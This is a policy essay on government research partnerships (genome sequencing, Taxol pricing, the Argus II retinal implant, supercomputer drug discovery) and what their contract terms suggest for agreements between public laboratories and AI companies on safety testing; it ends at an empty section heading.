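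Celera argued that private investors were paying for a faster result and needed a way to earn their money back. If it put everything in a public database, a competitor could repackage and sell the data. Celera also said much of what its customers paid for was the software and analysis that made the sequence useful.

Scientists in the public project replied that the sequence was raw material for all of biology, so nobody should have to ask permission to use it. They argued that rapid release would also reduce duplicated work and make it harder to patent genes whose function nobody yet understood. They objected that Celera could combine their data with its own, while they could not do the same with Celera's.

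Celera had a fair point about speed. After it began competing with the public project, the project's leaders moved the completion date up to 2003 and met it. But Celera's subscription business ended in 2005, when the company released its human sequence to the public.

The public rule would be useful in AI safety. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a common safeguard fails when users ask about a particular pathogen. If only the company that paid for the test learns of this, its competitors may go on selling models with the same weakness, and someone planning an attack can choose one of those. A CRADA's secrecy terms could keep the finding from those competitors for years, whereas a rule like the genome project's would give it to every developer almost immediately.

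An AI laboratory could not simply copy the 24-hour rule, because a detailed account of which answers help someone make a weapon could be dangerous to publish, while the human genome is safe for the public to read. The second-stage chromosome libraries suggest a better method, although the laboratories restricted those for reasons of quality. A laboratory could send sensitive findings to every developer that meets its security requirements and publish only what is safe for everyone. Each company would have to agree to this before testing began, whereas the public genome project did not need Celera's consent to release its data because it had its own money and DNA.

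### What the genome project earned

The most widely quoted measure of the project's success, a return of $141 for every dollar, comes from Battelle, one of the partners that now run Los Alamos. Battelle's *Economic Impact of the Human Genome Project* (2011) estimated that genome sequencing and related research and industry had generated $796 billion in economic output and 3.8 million job-years between 1988 and 2010. A job-year is one person's employment for a year.

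Battelle used an input-output model, which follows money through the economy. When a genomics company buys chemicals, for example, the supplier pays its own staff and suppliers, who then spend some of that money. The model adds up all this activity. Battelle compared the total with the $3.8 billion the federal government spent on the project, or $5.6 billion at 2010 prices.

The comparison greatly overstates the project's return because Battelle included later research and private companies' spending in the economic output, but counted only the original federal programme as the cost. Its 2013 update used a broader figure for federal research and put the output at $965 billion for an investment of $14.5 billion, according to the update's sponsor, United for Medical Research (2013). That works out to about $67 per dollar, less than half the earlier figure.

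Economists had more basic objections, some of which Drake reported in *What is the Human Genome Worth?* soon after the first study appeared. The model counts scientists' salaries as a benefit, although they are a cost to the taxpayer. It also leaves out what other countries spent. Robert Topel, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that economic output is the wrong measure for health research. Mike the Mad Biologist's blog post *The Human Genome Project Is Responsible for Eleventy Gajillion Dollars* (2013) quotes him and reports that critics suggested looking at patients' health and at new drugs and diagnostic tests.

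The study's origins are another reason for caution. Gitlin, a policy analyst at the National Human Genome Research Institute, noted that it was commissioned by the foundation of Life Technologies, a company that sold sequencing machines. Because Battelle manages government laboratories, it also had an interest in showing that federal research pays.

Celera makes the sum still harder to attribute to the government. Battelle's press release *$3.8 Billion Investment in Human Genome Project Drove $796 Billion* (2011) called Celera's work a "companion private project". But Celera set out to produce a human genome sequence with private money, so even if the public project had stopped in 1998, companies would probably have had a sequence to work with, though they would have had to pay Celera for it. Part of the public project's benefit after 1998 was therefore that it made the sequence free, and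 Battelle's model does not measure the value of free access.

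## Taxol and the dispute over public return

The cancer drug Taxol came out of a CRADA with the National Cancer Institute, a federal laboratory within the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute is not a DOE laboratory, but it signs CRADAs under the same law. Unlike the genome laboratories, which had let anyone use their DNA sequences, the institute gave Bristol-Myers Squibb exclusive use of its trial data. Patients could buy the drug two years later. By the end of 2002, the company had sold more than $9 billion of it, and NIH had received $35 million in royalties.

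### From yew bark to an approved drug

In 1958 the institute began a programme that screened 35,000 plant species for substances that fight cancer. Researchers at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina found in 1963 that an extract from the bark of the Pacific yew acted against tumours. In 1971 they isolated the compound responsible, paclitaxel, which Bristol-Myers Squibb later sold as Taxol. Scientists at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine worked out in 1979 how it stops cells from dividing. A dividing cell pulls its chromosomes apart with fibres built from a protein called tubulin, and it must be able to dismantle those fibres. Paclitaxel prevents it from doing so. This history comes from *Technology Transfer* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office).

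The institute began trials in 1983, and by 1989 two studies had shown good results in ovarian cancer. But fewer than 500 patients had received the drug, because one kilogram required 10,000 to 30,000 pounds of dried bark. The institute also could not bring the drug to market itself, because applicants to the FDA must describe the plant where they will make the drug, and NIH has none.

In August 1989 NIH advertised for a partner. Twenty companies replied and four applied. Reviewers scored the four applicants on nine criteria, including the ability to sell the drug at a reasonable price. Bristol-Myers Squibb finished far ahead, and no rival beat it on any criterion, although the reviewers discussed pricing as one of its weaknesses.

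The CRADA took effect on January 23, 1991. The company agreed to supply paclitaxel for the institute's trials and to look for sources other than the Pacific yew. In return, it alone received the data from all the institute's paclitaxel studies, including those from before the agreement. By April 1992 the company was shipping 50,000 free vials a month, which required at least 15,000 pounds of bark.

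Bristol-Myers Squibb applied to the FDA in July 1992, only 18 months after the CRADA began, and won approval of Taxol for advanced ovarian cancer on December 29. The institute had run or funded five of the six studies in the application. According to company officials, those five had 186 patients in total and the company's one trial had 159, so the public share of the evidence was smaller by patient count than by number of studies.

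Few treatments for ovarian or breast cancer existed when Taxol appeared. The FDA approved it for breast cancer in 1994 and later for a type of lung cancer and AIDS-related Kaposi's sarcoma. By the end of 1997 the institute had treated 28,882 patients in its trials. By 2003 more than a million patients had taken Taxol, according to company figures that NIH passed on to GAO.

### What the public spent and received

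GAO collected the following figures, none of them adjusted for inflation.

| Amount | What it covers | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| $484 million | NIH research involving paclitaxel, 1977–2002 | NIH's yearly spending on every study that used the drug, even as standard care in tests of other treatments |
| $183 million | The part of that research up to the end of the CRADA in 1997 | The same |
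| $96 million | Clinical trials that supported the CRADA | NIH's estimate, including earlier trials whose data went to the company |
| $16 million | The company's payments toward those trials | NIH's figure |
| $92 million | Free drug for NIH | GAO's estimate, at prices some federal agencies pay |
| $1 billion | The company's spending on development after it signed the CRADA | Company officials' statement; includes payments to NIH |
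| $9 billion | Worldwide sales, 1993–2002 | Company data |
| $35 million | Royalties to NIH through 2002 | 0.5% of worldwide sales under a 1996 licence |
| $687 million | Medicare payments for Taxol, 1994–1999 | Federal insurance data |

A critic can compare the $484 million spent on research with the $35 million in royalties and conclude that the public did very badly. NIH objected that most of the research spending had little to do with the partnership, and $301 million of it did come after the CRADA had ended. By NIH's calculation, the government received more than $200 million, over twice the $96 million it counted as spending. That total included the company's payments, the royalties and the free drug, which NIH valued at $151 million using wholesale list prices.

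Even with GAO's lower value for the drug, the government received $143 million. Both calculations value the vials at the price a buyer would have paid, though the vials presumably cost the company less to make. Many of them also went into trials whose data only Bristol-Myers Squibb could use. The $96 million leaves out the laboratory research before the trials. A fair total for the public's investment is probably between $96 million and $183 million, plus whatever the government spent before 1977, which NIH could not estimate.

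The public therefore paid for most of the work that discovered the drug and first showed that it helped patients. If its figure of $1 billion is right, the company paid for most of the later work: further trials, the FDA application and the search for new sources of paclitaxel.

Taxpayers also bought the finished drug. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, accounted for more than a fifth of Taxol's US sales in 1999. In late 2002 it paid 6.6 times as much for Taxol as federal agencies that buy drugs directly did, compared with an average of 3.0 times as much for 12 other cancer drugs. Medicare based its payments on list prices that manufacturers reported, so NIH's negotiators were not responsible for all of this gap.

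### NIH's bargaining position

NIH had no patent on paclitaxel, and it was too late to apply for one because scientists had already published the compound's structure and its effect on tumours. NIH could offer only data, but the data helped the company obtain a monopoly. Under a 1984 law, a company that wins approval for a new compound gets five years without generic competition, even if nobody holds a patent.

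Bristol-Myers Squibb then extended its monopoly. It obtained two patents on ways of giving the drug to patients, in June and September 1997. When generic manufacturers applied in July 1997 to sell paclitaxel, the company sued them, and the suit by law delayed them for another 30 months. Generic versions reached the market in late 2000. Taxol's worldwide sales from 1998 to 2000 came to $4.2 billion, nearly half of the ten-year total.

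NIH could have asked the company to give up some of its exclusivity, but GAO knew of no such discussion. NIH could also have set a royalty in the CRADA. Instead it negotiated a 0.5% royalty in 1996, three years after Taxol went on sale, and only for three later inventions: a way to reduce side effects at high doses, a 96-hour infusion, and a combination with another cancer drug. The company considered these inventions narrow and risky and never used them in an application to the FDA. Since the company could do without them, 0.5% was not obviously too low.

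Florida State University negotiated a royalty that GAO estimated at about 4.2% of Taxol sales, more than eight times NIH's rate. With about $2 million from NIH, the university's researchers had developed a way to make paclitaxel from a more plentiful yew. Bristol-Myers Squibb needed this process to end its dependence on scarce bark. The company had needed the institute's trial data just as much, but NIH accepted free drug and contributions to trials in exchange for the data, without a share of sales.

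NIH had reasons not to push harder on royalties and price. The second-ranked applicant had never developed a drug in the United States, and new negotiations would have taken time that patients with advanced cancer did not have. NIH also ranks income last among its four goals for technology transfer, behind scientific discovery, speed and patient access. GAO agreed that the public health benefit was clear but questioned whether NIH had used its authority to get the best value on both.

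A laboratory that tests AI models has less to bargain with than the institute had. Bristol-Myers Squibb could not sell Taxol without trial results, but an AI company can usually release a model without having a laboratory test it.

### The reasonable pricing clause

NIH already had a policy on drug prices when it signed the Taxol agreement. In 1987 the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had introduced AZT, an AIDS drug, at $8,000 to $10,000 a year. National Cancer Institute scientists had helped develop AZT, so the public expected a lower price, although no CRADA or exclusive licence covered the drug. The Public Health Service, NIH's parent body, responded in 1989 by adding a "reasonable pricing" clause to its model CRADA and exclusive licence.

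The clause expressed a concern that a product's price should bear a "reasonable relationship" to the public's investment and the public's health needs. NIH could require a company with an exclusive licence to support its price with evidence. But the Public Health Service set no formula, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Agency Drops Reasonable-Price Rule on Shared-Research Drugs*. The model licence also did not let the government dictate prices.

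The Taxol CRADA had an even weaker version of the clause. Bristol-Myers Squibb agreed to take the public's investment and health needs into account, but it did not have to provide evidence. NIH told GAO that it had gathered evidence anyway and found the price fair. Taxol cost less than the median for recently approved cancer drugs and less than it did in Canada, and the company gave it free to patients who could not afford it. NIH considered analysing the company's costs but decided against it. The clause was meant to make the price reflect the public's investment, but NIH's comparison showed only that the price was normal for a cancer drug.

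NIH also encouraged competition. In 1992 it signed a CRADA with another company, Rhône-Poulenc Rorer, to develop a related drug called Taxotere, which the FDA approved in 1996.

Companies disliked the clause from the start. The Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter, reported that Merck was understood to have refused any CRADA that contained it, and that an NIH researcher said Pfizer had insisted on deleting it from a CRADA. NIH held two public forums on the clause in 1994. One advisory panel unanimously recommended removing it from standard CRADAs, BioWorld reported. The second forum's panel, which included patient and consumer advocates, was sharply divided. According to BioWorld's *The reasonable pricing clause controversy*, its members discussed applying the clause selectively and exempting research on rare diseases.

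NIH's director, Harold Varmus, dropped the clause in April 1995. He argued that it had driven companies away without benefiting the public, and that NIH's expertise was in research, not pricing. NIH acknowledged in its announcement that CRADAs had led to only six products, including Taxol, and that none had an exclusive licence. The standard clause had therefore never applied to a product on the market, so it could hardly have lowered any prices by then, although it could already discourage companies from signing.

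### Whether the clause drove companies away

A laboratory that wants safety conditions in a CRADA with an AI company will probably hear that such terms drive partners away. NIH's experience is some of the best evidence on this point, but people often misread it. In 2021 the advocacy group Conservatives for Property Rights told the government that NIH had signed 42 CRADAs in 1989 and an average of 32 a year over the next six years. The group wrote that the number rose to 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997, after NIH dropped the clause.

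Love (2021) pointed out in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* that these figures mix two kinds of agreement. In 1996 NIH introduced a "materials CRADA", similar to the agreements scientists already used to obtain research materials. Excluding materials CRADAs, NIH signed 44 CRADAs in 1996 and 32 in 1997. The 1997 figure matched the average under the clause.

A longer comparison also shows no surge. Standard CRADAs averaged 32 a year from 1990 to 1995 and 41 a year from 1996 to 2001, a 28% increase. NIH's average budget grew by 61% between the same periods, so standard CRADAs per billion dollars of budget fell from 3.3 to 2.7. If the clause had been keeping large numbers of companies away, removing it should have had a clearer effect.

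The clause may have done harm despite these counts. The number of CRADAs doubled in 1988 and again in 1989, then stopped growing once the clause was in place. The clause may have been the cause, or the first rush after the 1986 law may have ended. Materials CRADAs may also deserve some weight. NIH scientists had complained that companies were reluctant to share research materials, so some of the 121 materials CRADAs in 1997 may have been exchanges that companies would have refused earlier. Love considers them mostly old agreements under a new name. Their number fell to 14 in 2019, when no pricing clause was in force.

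A count also gives Merck the same weight as a small start-up, so it could miss the loss of a few important partners. The reports about Merck and Pfizer suggest that the clause made some valuable projects harder to arrange, but the numbers do not support the claim that it caused a general collapse in cooperation.

### Access plans since 2025

Since October 1, 2025, NIH has required companies that want to license its patents for drugs, vaccines or medical devices to submit a plan for getting the product to patients. The Biden administration issued the policy in January 2025, and the Trump administration replaced it in July with a slightly revised version. Each plan must address affordability, but only as far as is "commercially reasonable" (NIH 2025). The plan becomes part of the licence, and if a company violates it, NIH can charge an extra royalty or end the company's exclusive rights.

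Companies can choose their own methods. The Petrie-Flom Center's *NIH's Access Planning Policy for Patent Licenses* lists suggestions from NIH, such as matching prices in other developed countries or lowering the price once sales reach a set level. The National Health Council's *NHC comments on National Institutes of Health NIH Office of Science Policy* warned before the policy took effect that it could deter companies, as the old clause had. NIH signed only 38 commercial patent licences in 2024, so it will be hard to tell soon whether the policy is deterring companies.

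In December 2023 NIST proposed letting agencies consider price when deciding whether to use march-in rights. The proposal was still not final in March 2026, according to *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a summary of a GAO report by the law firm Jones Day. Studies that GAO cited suggest that as few as 18 of the 883 drugs approved since 1985 might qualify for march-in.

The access policy would have done little to lower the price of Taxol. It applies only to patents that the government wholly owns, and nobody had a patent on paclitaxel itself. Florida State's patent would have been exempt because the university owned it. NIH's three later inventions would have qualified, but Bristol-Myers Squibb could sell Taxol without them. When an agency's main contribution is trial data or test results, it still has to negotiate any conditions on price or access in the CRADA.

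## The artificial retina and the company that stopped supporting it

Second Sight Medical Products was the commercial partner of six national laboratories in a project on which DOE spent $75.2 million. The company made the Argus II, an electronic retinal implant for blind people, but stopped producing it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. People with the implant had no other manufacturer to turn to, whereas patients taking Taxol could get the same drug from other companies after Bristol-Myers Squibb lost its monopoly.

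### How the implant works

Rods and cones at the back of the eye turn light into signals, which other nerve cells in the retina process and send down the optic nerve to the brain. Retinitis pigmentosa, a disease that can run in families and affects about one American in 4,000, destroys the rods and cones but leaves some of the other nerve cells alive. The Argus II stimulates those surviving cells directly.

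A small camera on the patient's glasses sends video down a wire to a processor worn on the belt. The processor can bring out edges and contrast before it converts the picture into a pattern of electrical pulses. A coil on the glasses then sends the pattern, along with power for the implant, by radio to a second coil on the eye. The implant delivers the pulses through a grid of 60 platinum electrodes, 55 of them in use, which a surgeon has tacked to the retina. The pulses make nearby nerve cells fire, and the patient sees spots of light.

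According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit*, clinic staff must also adjust the pulses for each patient from time to time and load the settings into that person's processor. So even a working implant is useless without the external equipment, and patients need people who know how to adjust the settings.

Sixty electrodes produce a very coarse picture. The grid covers 11 by 19 degrees of the visual field, roughly the area of two fists held side by side at arm's length. *Sight restoration reverses blindness-induced cross-modal functional connectivity changes* gives 20/1,260 as the best visual acuity for Argus II patients. Someone with that acuity sees at 20 feet the detail that a person with normal sight sees at 1,260 feet.

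An investigation by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reprinted by StatNano (2022), found that users see shades of grey that appear and disappear as they move their heads. Some could make out the white stripes of a crosswalk or the brightness of a face turned toward them, while others struggled with basic shapes. In its summary, the FDA told all users to keep using their canes and guide dogs.

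### What the laboratories contributed

The project began with Mark Humayun, an eye surgeon who later led it from the Doheny Eye Institute at the University of Southern California. In 1999, the Department of Energy (DOE) requested proposals for high-risk biomedical engineering and chose his as one of 17 to fund. Its support grew from $500,000 that year to roughly $7 million a year, according to DOE's *Overview of the Artificial Retina Project*.

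In 2004 the Department of Energy (DOE), its laboratories, the universities and Second Sight signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The *DOE Artificial Retina Project Fact Sheet* says the department chose Second Sight because no other company had successfully implanted an artificial retina in patients. Unlike in a standard CRADA, the partners agreed to share patent rights and royalties so that researchers could discuss their work freely within the group.

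The Department of Energy's *Artificial Retina Project Collaborators* lists the following division of work.

| Partner | Work |
|---|---|
| Argonne | Sealing the electronics against the eye's salty fluid, using a diamond coating |
| Brookhaven | Neuroscience imaging studies of the first model |
| Lawrence Livermore | Thin, flexible electrode grids that follow the curve of the retina |
| Los Alamos | Imaging and modelling of how the retina works |
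| Oak Ridge | Measuring how additional electrodes affect the signals; joint leadership of the project |
| Sandia | Microscopic mechanical parts, high-voltage components and specialised chips |
| Doheny Eye Institute | Medical direction, preclinical tests and tests in patients |
| University of California, Santa Cruz | Wireless communication and chip design |
| North Carolina State University | Modelling of heat and electromagnetic fields |
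| California Institute of Technology | Processing of the camera's images |
| Second Sight | Manufacturing, clinical trials and sales |

The laboratories contributed less to the Argus II than this list might suggest. Second Sight had implanted its first model, which had 16 electrodes, in six patients before it signed the CRADA. The company also developed the Argus II, and the only DOE-funded research on that model mentioned in the department's overview is some animal studies.

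The laboratories did most of their design work on a third model with more than 200 electrodes, which the partners hoped would let patients read and recognise faces. It was ready for preclinical testing, but the Department of Energy's funding ended in fiscal year 2011 and the model never reached the market. Energy Secretary Steven Chu still presented the artificial retina as an example of the "unique value" of the laboratories and research universities in the department's *FDA Approves First Bionic Eye for the Blind* (2013).

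The National Eye Institute and the National Science Foundation funded the technology along with DOE. Optometry Times' *Second Sight receives FDA approval for Argus II system* put total public investment at more than $100 million and private investment at another $100 million, so taxpayers had paid for about half of the technology's development by the time the FDA approved it.

### The trial and the approval of 2013

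Second Sight tested the Argus II in 30 patients and compared their vision with the device on and off. With it on, 96% were better at locating a white square on a screen, and 57% were better at telling which way a bar was moving. Observers also rated the patients on 35 everyday tasks. On average, 24 were easier with the device on and two were harder, according to *Effects of the Argus II Retinal Prosthesis System*. These results show that the implant gave patients usable visual information, but the group was small and tested in clinical settings.

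The implant carried considerable risks. Healio (2012) reported that, before the approval, the study had recorded 23 serious and 140 non-serious adverse events related to the device or the surgery. Four patients had 57% of the serious events. Within five years of surgery, 12 of the 30 patients had at least one serious event, such as an infection inside the eye or erosion of the membrane that covers it. Two implants had failed because they lost the radio link with the glasses.

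An FDA advisory panel voted 19–0 that the probable benefits outweighed the risks, and the agency approved the device on February 13, 2013, under a humanitarian exemption for devices that serve fewer than 4,000 Americans a year. The exemption requires a company to show that its device is reasonably safe and probably beneficial, but not to prove that it is effective. More than 350 people worldwide eventually received an Argus II, according to Bajaj, Dagnelie and colleagues at the American Academy of Ophthalmology.

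Aries Arditi, a vision scientist and one of the trial's principal investigators, came to think Second Sight had promised too much. He told IEEE Spectrum that he had studied nearly all the American trial participants and found weaknesses in the quality of their vision, but that the company would not let him publish. Second Sight said it disagreed with his analysis and had discouraged him from publishing it. A scientist who finds a fault in an AI company's model could face the same pressure.

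### How patients lost support

Second Sight charged about $150,000 for an Argus II in the United States and still lost money. It employed its own specialists to train patients, often for months or years, and the market was smaller than it had expected. On July 18, 2019, the company wrote to patients that it was phasing out the retinal implant to concentrate on Orion, a brain implant for blindness. It promised to keep a full team of support staff and said it had secured the supplies patients would need.

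The promise lasted less than a year. On March 30, 2020, Second Sight laid off most of its remaining employees, citing the pandemic's effect on its ability to raise money. Within weeks, most of its manufacturing equipment and scientific instruments were up for auction. The company did not tell its patients. Terry Byland, who had a Second Sight implant in each eye and had promoted the technology for years, heard the news from someone else.

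Ross Doerr, who had received his implant in 2019, soon needed an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour. An MRI machine's magnetic field can interact with the implant, so clinics had instructions to contact Second Sight before a scan. Nobody at the company answered, so Doerr had a CT scan instead. It found nothing, but he told IEEE Spectrum that he still did not know whether he had a tumour.

Jeroen Perk, a Dutch user, lost his artificial vision when he dropped his processor and it shattered. He got the system working again with help from a former user and a doctor who had a spare. But trading old parts is risky. The FDA's summary warns patients to use only a processor programmed for them, because another one might overstimulate the eye.

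Second Sight was still in business in 2013 when Barbara Campbell's system shut down in a New York subway station, but the company could not fix it. She left the failed implant in her eye because she did not want to risk another operation. Better support would have given patients new glasses, processors and advice, but even a financially sound company could not repair the implant itself.

### The technology and the patients since 2020

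Brusco (2021) reported that in March 2021 the FDA approved redesigned glasses and a more powerful processor for use with existing implants. Three months later Second Sight raised $57.5 million from investors, but it promised to focus on Orion. After IEEE Spectrum contacted Second Sight, the company wrote to users and doctors, offering "virtual support" and a limited supply of replacement glasses and processors.

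Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, a company developing drug implants, in August 2022. The vision business became a subsidiary called Cortigent, which had 14 employees a year later. IEEE Spectrum reported in a follow-up article, reprinted by StatNano (2023), that Argus II users could expect a dwindling supply of replacement parts and no upgrades. AccessGUDID, the US device database, now lists the processor as "Not in Commercial Distribution" (*Argus II Video Processing Unit (VPU)*).

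The hardware may keep working for many years after support ends. Vivani Medical, Cortigent's parent company, said in *Vivani Subsidiary Cortigent to Present Orion System's Advanced Brain Implant Technology* (2026) that the electrode grid had proved safe and functional for more than 17 years after implantation.

Orion is still experimental. Six people received it in a trial that had $6.4 million in NIH support and ended in March 2025. Vivani Medical's *Vivani Subsidiary Cortigent Presents Promising 6-Year Early Feasibility Study Results* (2026) reported that every device had kept working, but surgeons had removed four of the six. Cortigent is planning a larger trial. NIH was funding Orion, the successor, while users of the first product lost their support. It could have made further Orion funding conditional on help for those users.

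### What the agreements required

According to DOE's fact sheet, the CRADA made Second Sight responsible for producing the devices under FDA rules and for their "eventual commercial distribution to patients". Neither the fact sheet nor the project overview mentions repairs, spare parts or what would happen if the company failed. DOE's funding for the project had ended about eight years before patients needed help.

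The FDA required Second Sight to keep monitoring the device after selling it. Under the approval order, FDA (2013), the company had to follow the original trial patients for ten years, enrol 53 people in a new five-year study, and report serious injuries and malfunctions. But the order did not require the company to keep spare parts or help users. It limited the device to patients who were "willing and able" to receive follow-up care, fitting and rehabilitation, without making anyone responsible for providing these services for as long as the implant lasted.

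The government's rights to inventions from the joint project would not have solved the problem either, because Second Sight had developed much of the Argus II itself. A new manufacturer would also have needed the software and drawings, engineers who understood both, and the FDA's permission for any change that affected safety.

In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg compares the patients' situation to "bricking", when a smart device stops working because its maker no longer supports it. People can replace a bricked household gadget, but removing a retinal implant requires surgery.

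### What a duty of support could look like

A better agreement would have made Second Sight prepare for failure while it still had money. It could have required the company to store spare processors and deposit its software and repair instructions with an independent organization, which would release them if support ended. It could also have required a reserve fund that creditors could not claim. The fund matters most because a bankrupt company cannot pay support staff, even if it promised to keep helping patients.

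If Second Sight had set aside 5% of the US price, or $7,500, for each of 350 devices, it would have had a fund of about $2.6 million. That might have paid a few people to program processors and advise doctors for several years, though it would not have kept a factory open. Second Sight was already losing money on each sale and could reasonably have objected, but DOE could have paid into the fund itself, for a small fraction of what it spent on the research.

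The same problem can arise when an AI company supplies a safety-critical system, such as a filter that blocks questions about building weapons. The filter needs more upkeep than an implant because users keep finding ways around it, and a version that works with one model may miss dangerous answers from the next. The company may stop maintaining the filter because it loses interest or runs out of money. The government may also end the relationship, as happened with Anthropic's federal work.

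An agreement could require the company to give several months' notice before it withdraws the filter and to keep the old version running until the laboratory has tested a replacement. The agreement would also need to require the laboratory to keep enough qualified staff to update the tests.

Depositing a copy with a third party is easier for a filter than for a frontier model, because someone could steal the model's weights. A secure government site might hold the weights, but many companies would refuse. The parties can instead agree on what happens if nobody maintains the filter. Second Sight's patients lost their artificial vision when their equipment failed, but shutting down an AI model may be safer than running it without a working filter. The contract could therefore require the company to stop offering the model until it has a working filter again.

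## Drug discovery with GSK and BridgeBio

Second Sight already had a device in patients when it signed its agreement with the laboratories. In two partnerships that began in 2017, drug companies worked with Lawrence Livermore at a much earlier stage, while they were still looking for the right molecule. The British company GSK contributed data to the ATOM consortium, which released its modelling software publicly. BridgeBio Oncology Therapeutics, based in California, signed its own agreements and now has three cancer drugs in human trials.

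Both partnerships also included the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research in Maryland. The National Cancer Institute owns Frederick, and a contractor, Leidos Biomedical Research, runs it. Despite its name, it is not one of DOE's 17 laboratories.

### What ATOM set out to do

GSK, Livermore, Frederick and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) launched ATOM (Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine) in October 2017. Drug developers start with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it and seems safe enough to try in people. According to UCSF's *Public-Private Consortium Aims to Cut Preclinical Cancer Drug Discovery* (2017), this process took about six years, and ATOM aimed to cut it to 12 months.

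*Precision Medicine as an Accelerator for Next Generation Cognitive Supercomputing* (2018), an insider account of ATOM, estimated that the phase before human trials takes 5.5 years on average and accounts for a third of a drug's development cost. So even if ATOM had succeeded completely, the other two-thirds of the cost would have remained.

The same paper estimates that chemists could in principle make about 10^60 different small molecules. A computer that checked a trillion per second would need 10^48 seconds to check them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. A drug company therefore has to choose a tiny fraction to examine, and its best guide is the results from molecules it has already tested.

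GSK contributed that experience as biological test data on millions of compounds. The data on failed compounds are especially useful because a computer model cannot learn what makes a molecule poisonous from safe ones alone. Companies have little reason to publish such failures.

### The design loop

ATOM's method was a loop with four steps. In the first, scientists trained models to predict a molecule's properties from its structure. They described each tested compound in numbers, for example by recording which groups of atoms it contained, and the models learned how those numbers related to the test results. Separate models might predict whether a molecule sticks to the target, how quickly the liver removes it and whether it disturbs the heart.

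Next, a program proposes new molecules. It can alter or combine promising ones, score the results with all the models at once and keep the best. The traditional process is more sequential. Chemists may spend a year making a molecule stick to its target more tightly and then learn that the body cannot absorb it.

Chemists then make a small number of the proposed molecules and test them in the laboratory. Finally, the scientists add the results to the data and retrain the models. This step matters because a model is least reliable for molecules unlike those in its training data, and a program searching for something new will keep proposing such molecules.

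### How the members shared control and results

Each founder committed staff and money, according to Technology Networks' *Transforming drug discovery by accelerating the development of more effective therapies*. Livermore brought its supercomputers, and Frederick brought cancer biology, computational chemistry and support for sharing datasets openly. The members set up a joint headquarters in San Francisco's Mission Bay district. Physics Today's *Consortium aims to accelerate drug discovery process* (2018) called the consortium a three-year collaboration.

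The ATOM Consortium was open to new members. 1stOncology's *Numerate to join ATOM Consortium to Rapidly Accelerate Preclinical Drug Development* reported that Numerate, a company that designs drugs with algorithms, had signed a letter of intent to join. Numerate would get data and computing power to improve its own algorithms. Three more DOE laboratories, Argonne, Brookhaven and Oak Ridge, joined later. Drug Discovery Online's *ATOM Consortium Welcomes Three DOE National Laboratories To Accelerate Drug Discovery* called the platform "pre-competitive", meaning it served a stage of research at which rivals can still help each other.

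A public laboratory wants to publish its results, while a drug company does not want competitors to see its compounds. ATOM's modelling software, the ATOM Modeling PipeLine, covers the first step of the loop. It prepares data, then trains and tests models that predict a molecule's properties. *AMPL* (2019), which introduced the software, reports tests on a wide range of data about drug safety and how the body handles drugs. ATOM's members settled their conflicting interests by letting anyone use and change the code without making the datasets behind those tests public. The developers included some public datasets so that outsiders could at least repeat the procedure.

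This compromise let GSK's data improve a public tool without making the data public. It also prevents outside scientists from checking the paper's main results. A company with its own archive of test data gets more from the free software than a university that has none.

### What became of the one-year goal

There is no public evidence that ATOM ever took a cancer drug from target to clinical candidate in 12 months. When the three DOE laboratories joined, the consortium still aimed to cut the process to less than a year, though it now gave the existing timeline as five years instead of six. ATOM did produce the open software and expand its membership.

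That result is modest compared with the original promise, but three years was probably too short to test it. The consortium had to build its tools first, which would have left time for only one or two attempts at a 12-month discovery. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *2023 IPO Annual Report* (2024) lists ATOM among the successes of the laboratory's partnerships office, so the consortium continued past its first term. Its current status and GSK's role in it are unclear.

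### The RAS proteins and three drugs against them

BridgeBio and its partners started with a target, the RAS proteins, and set out to make drugs for it. RAS proteins act as switches inside cells. When one is on, it passes along signals that make the cell grow and divide, and a healthy cell soon turns it off again. Certain mutations leave the switch on, so the cell keeps dividing. The three drugs mainly concern KRAS, one member of the RAS family. The names of KRAS mutations, such as G12C and G12D, give the position of the changed building block in the protein and what replaced it.

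The first drugs against KRAS G12C attach to the protein only when it is off. A tumour can escape them if growth signals push more of its KRAS into the on state. BBO-8520 attaches in both states. BridgeBio Oncology Therapeutics reports that in laboratory tests it stayed potent when growth factors were present and when cells carried extra copies of the mutant gene. BBO-11818 also works in both states, but against several KRAS mutations.

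BBO-10203 targets PI3Kα, a protein that RAS activates, rather than RAS itself. PI3Kα helps tumours grow but also helps the body respond to insulin. Drugs that shut it down can therefore cause high blood sugar. BBO-10203 only stops RAS from activating PI3Kα, so the protein's other functions can continue.

### What the supercomputers contributed

Livermore's drug design platform combines AI with physics-based simulations. An AI model can quickly score a huge number of molecules, while a simulation calculates the forces between the atoms of a molecule and a protein, which takes far more computing. The team used the platform to narrow down which molecules to make and to improve the best ones, according to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI-DOE and BridgeBio Researchers Leverage HPC to Power Cancer Drug Discovery*. Chemists then needed fewer rounds of making and testing molecules.

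The work on BBO-8520 ran on three Livermore supercomputers, Ruby, Quartz and Lassen. The laboratory installed Ruby in 2020 and first used it for COVID-19 research. insideHPC's *Livermore Lab and BridgeBio Announce Human Trials for HPC-Discovered Cancer Drug* (2024) lists three public sources of funding for Ruby: the NNSA programme that simulates nuclear weapons, one of Livermore's own computing programmes and the pandemic relief law.

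In Tech Briefs' *How Computer-Aided Drug Discovery Is Leading to Revolutionary Cancer Treatment*, Felice Lightstone, who led Livermore's part of the project, called it DOE's "first true example" of supercomputing speeding up drug discovery. She cited the drug's entry into human trials. Reaching trials shows that a molecule is promising, but it doesn't show that anyone found it faster.

The dates do not show whether supercomputing sped up the work either. BridgeBio signed its agreement with Frederick in March 2017, and the partners announced the first human trial in June 2024, more than seven years later. That is longer than the 5.5-year average ATOM wanted to beat. The comparison is rough because the agreement covered KRAS drugs in general and the partners may have started on BBO-8520 well after 2017. To show a gain in speed, they would need to compare the project with similar ones that did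 not use a supercomputer.

### The agreements behind the drugs

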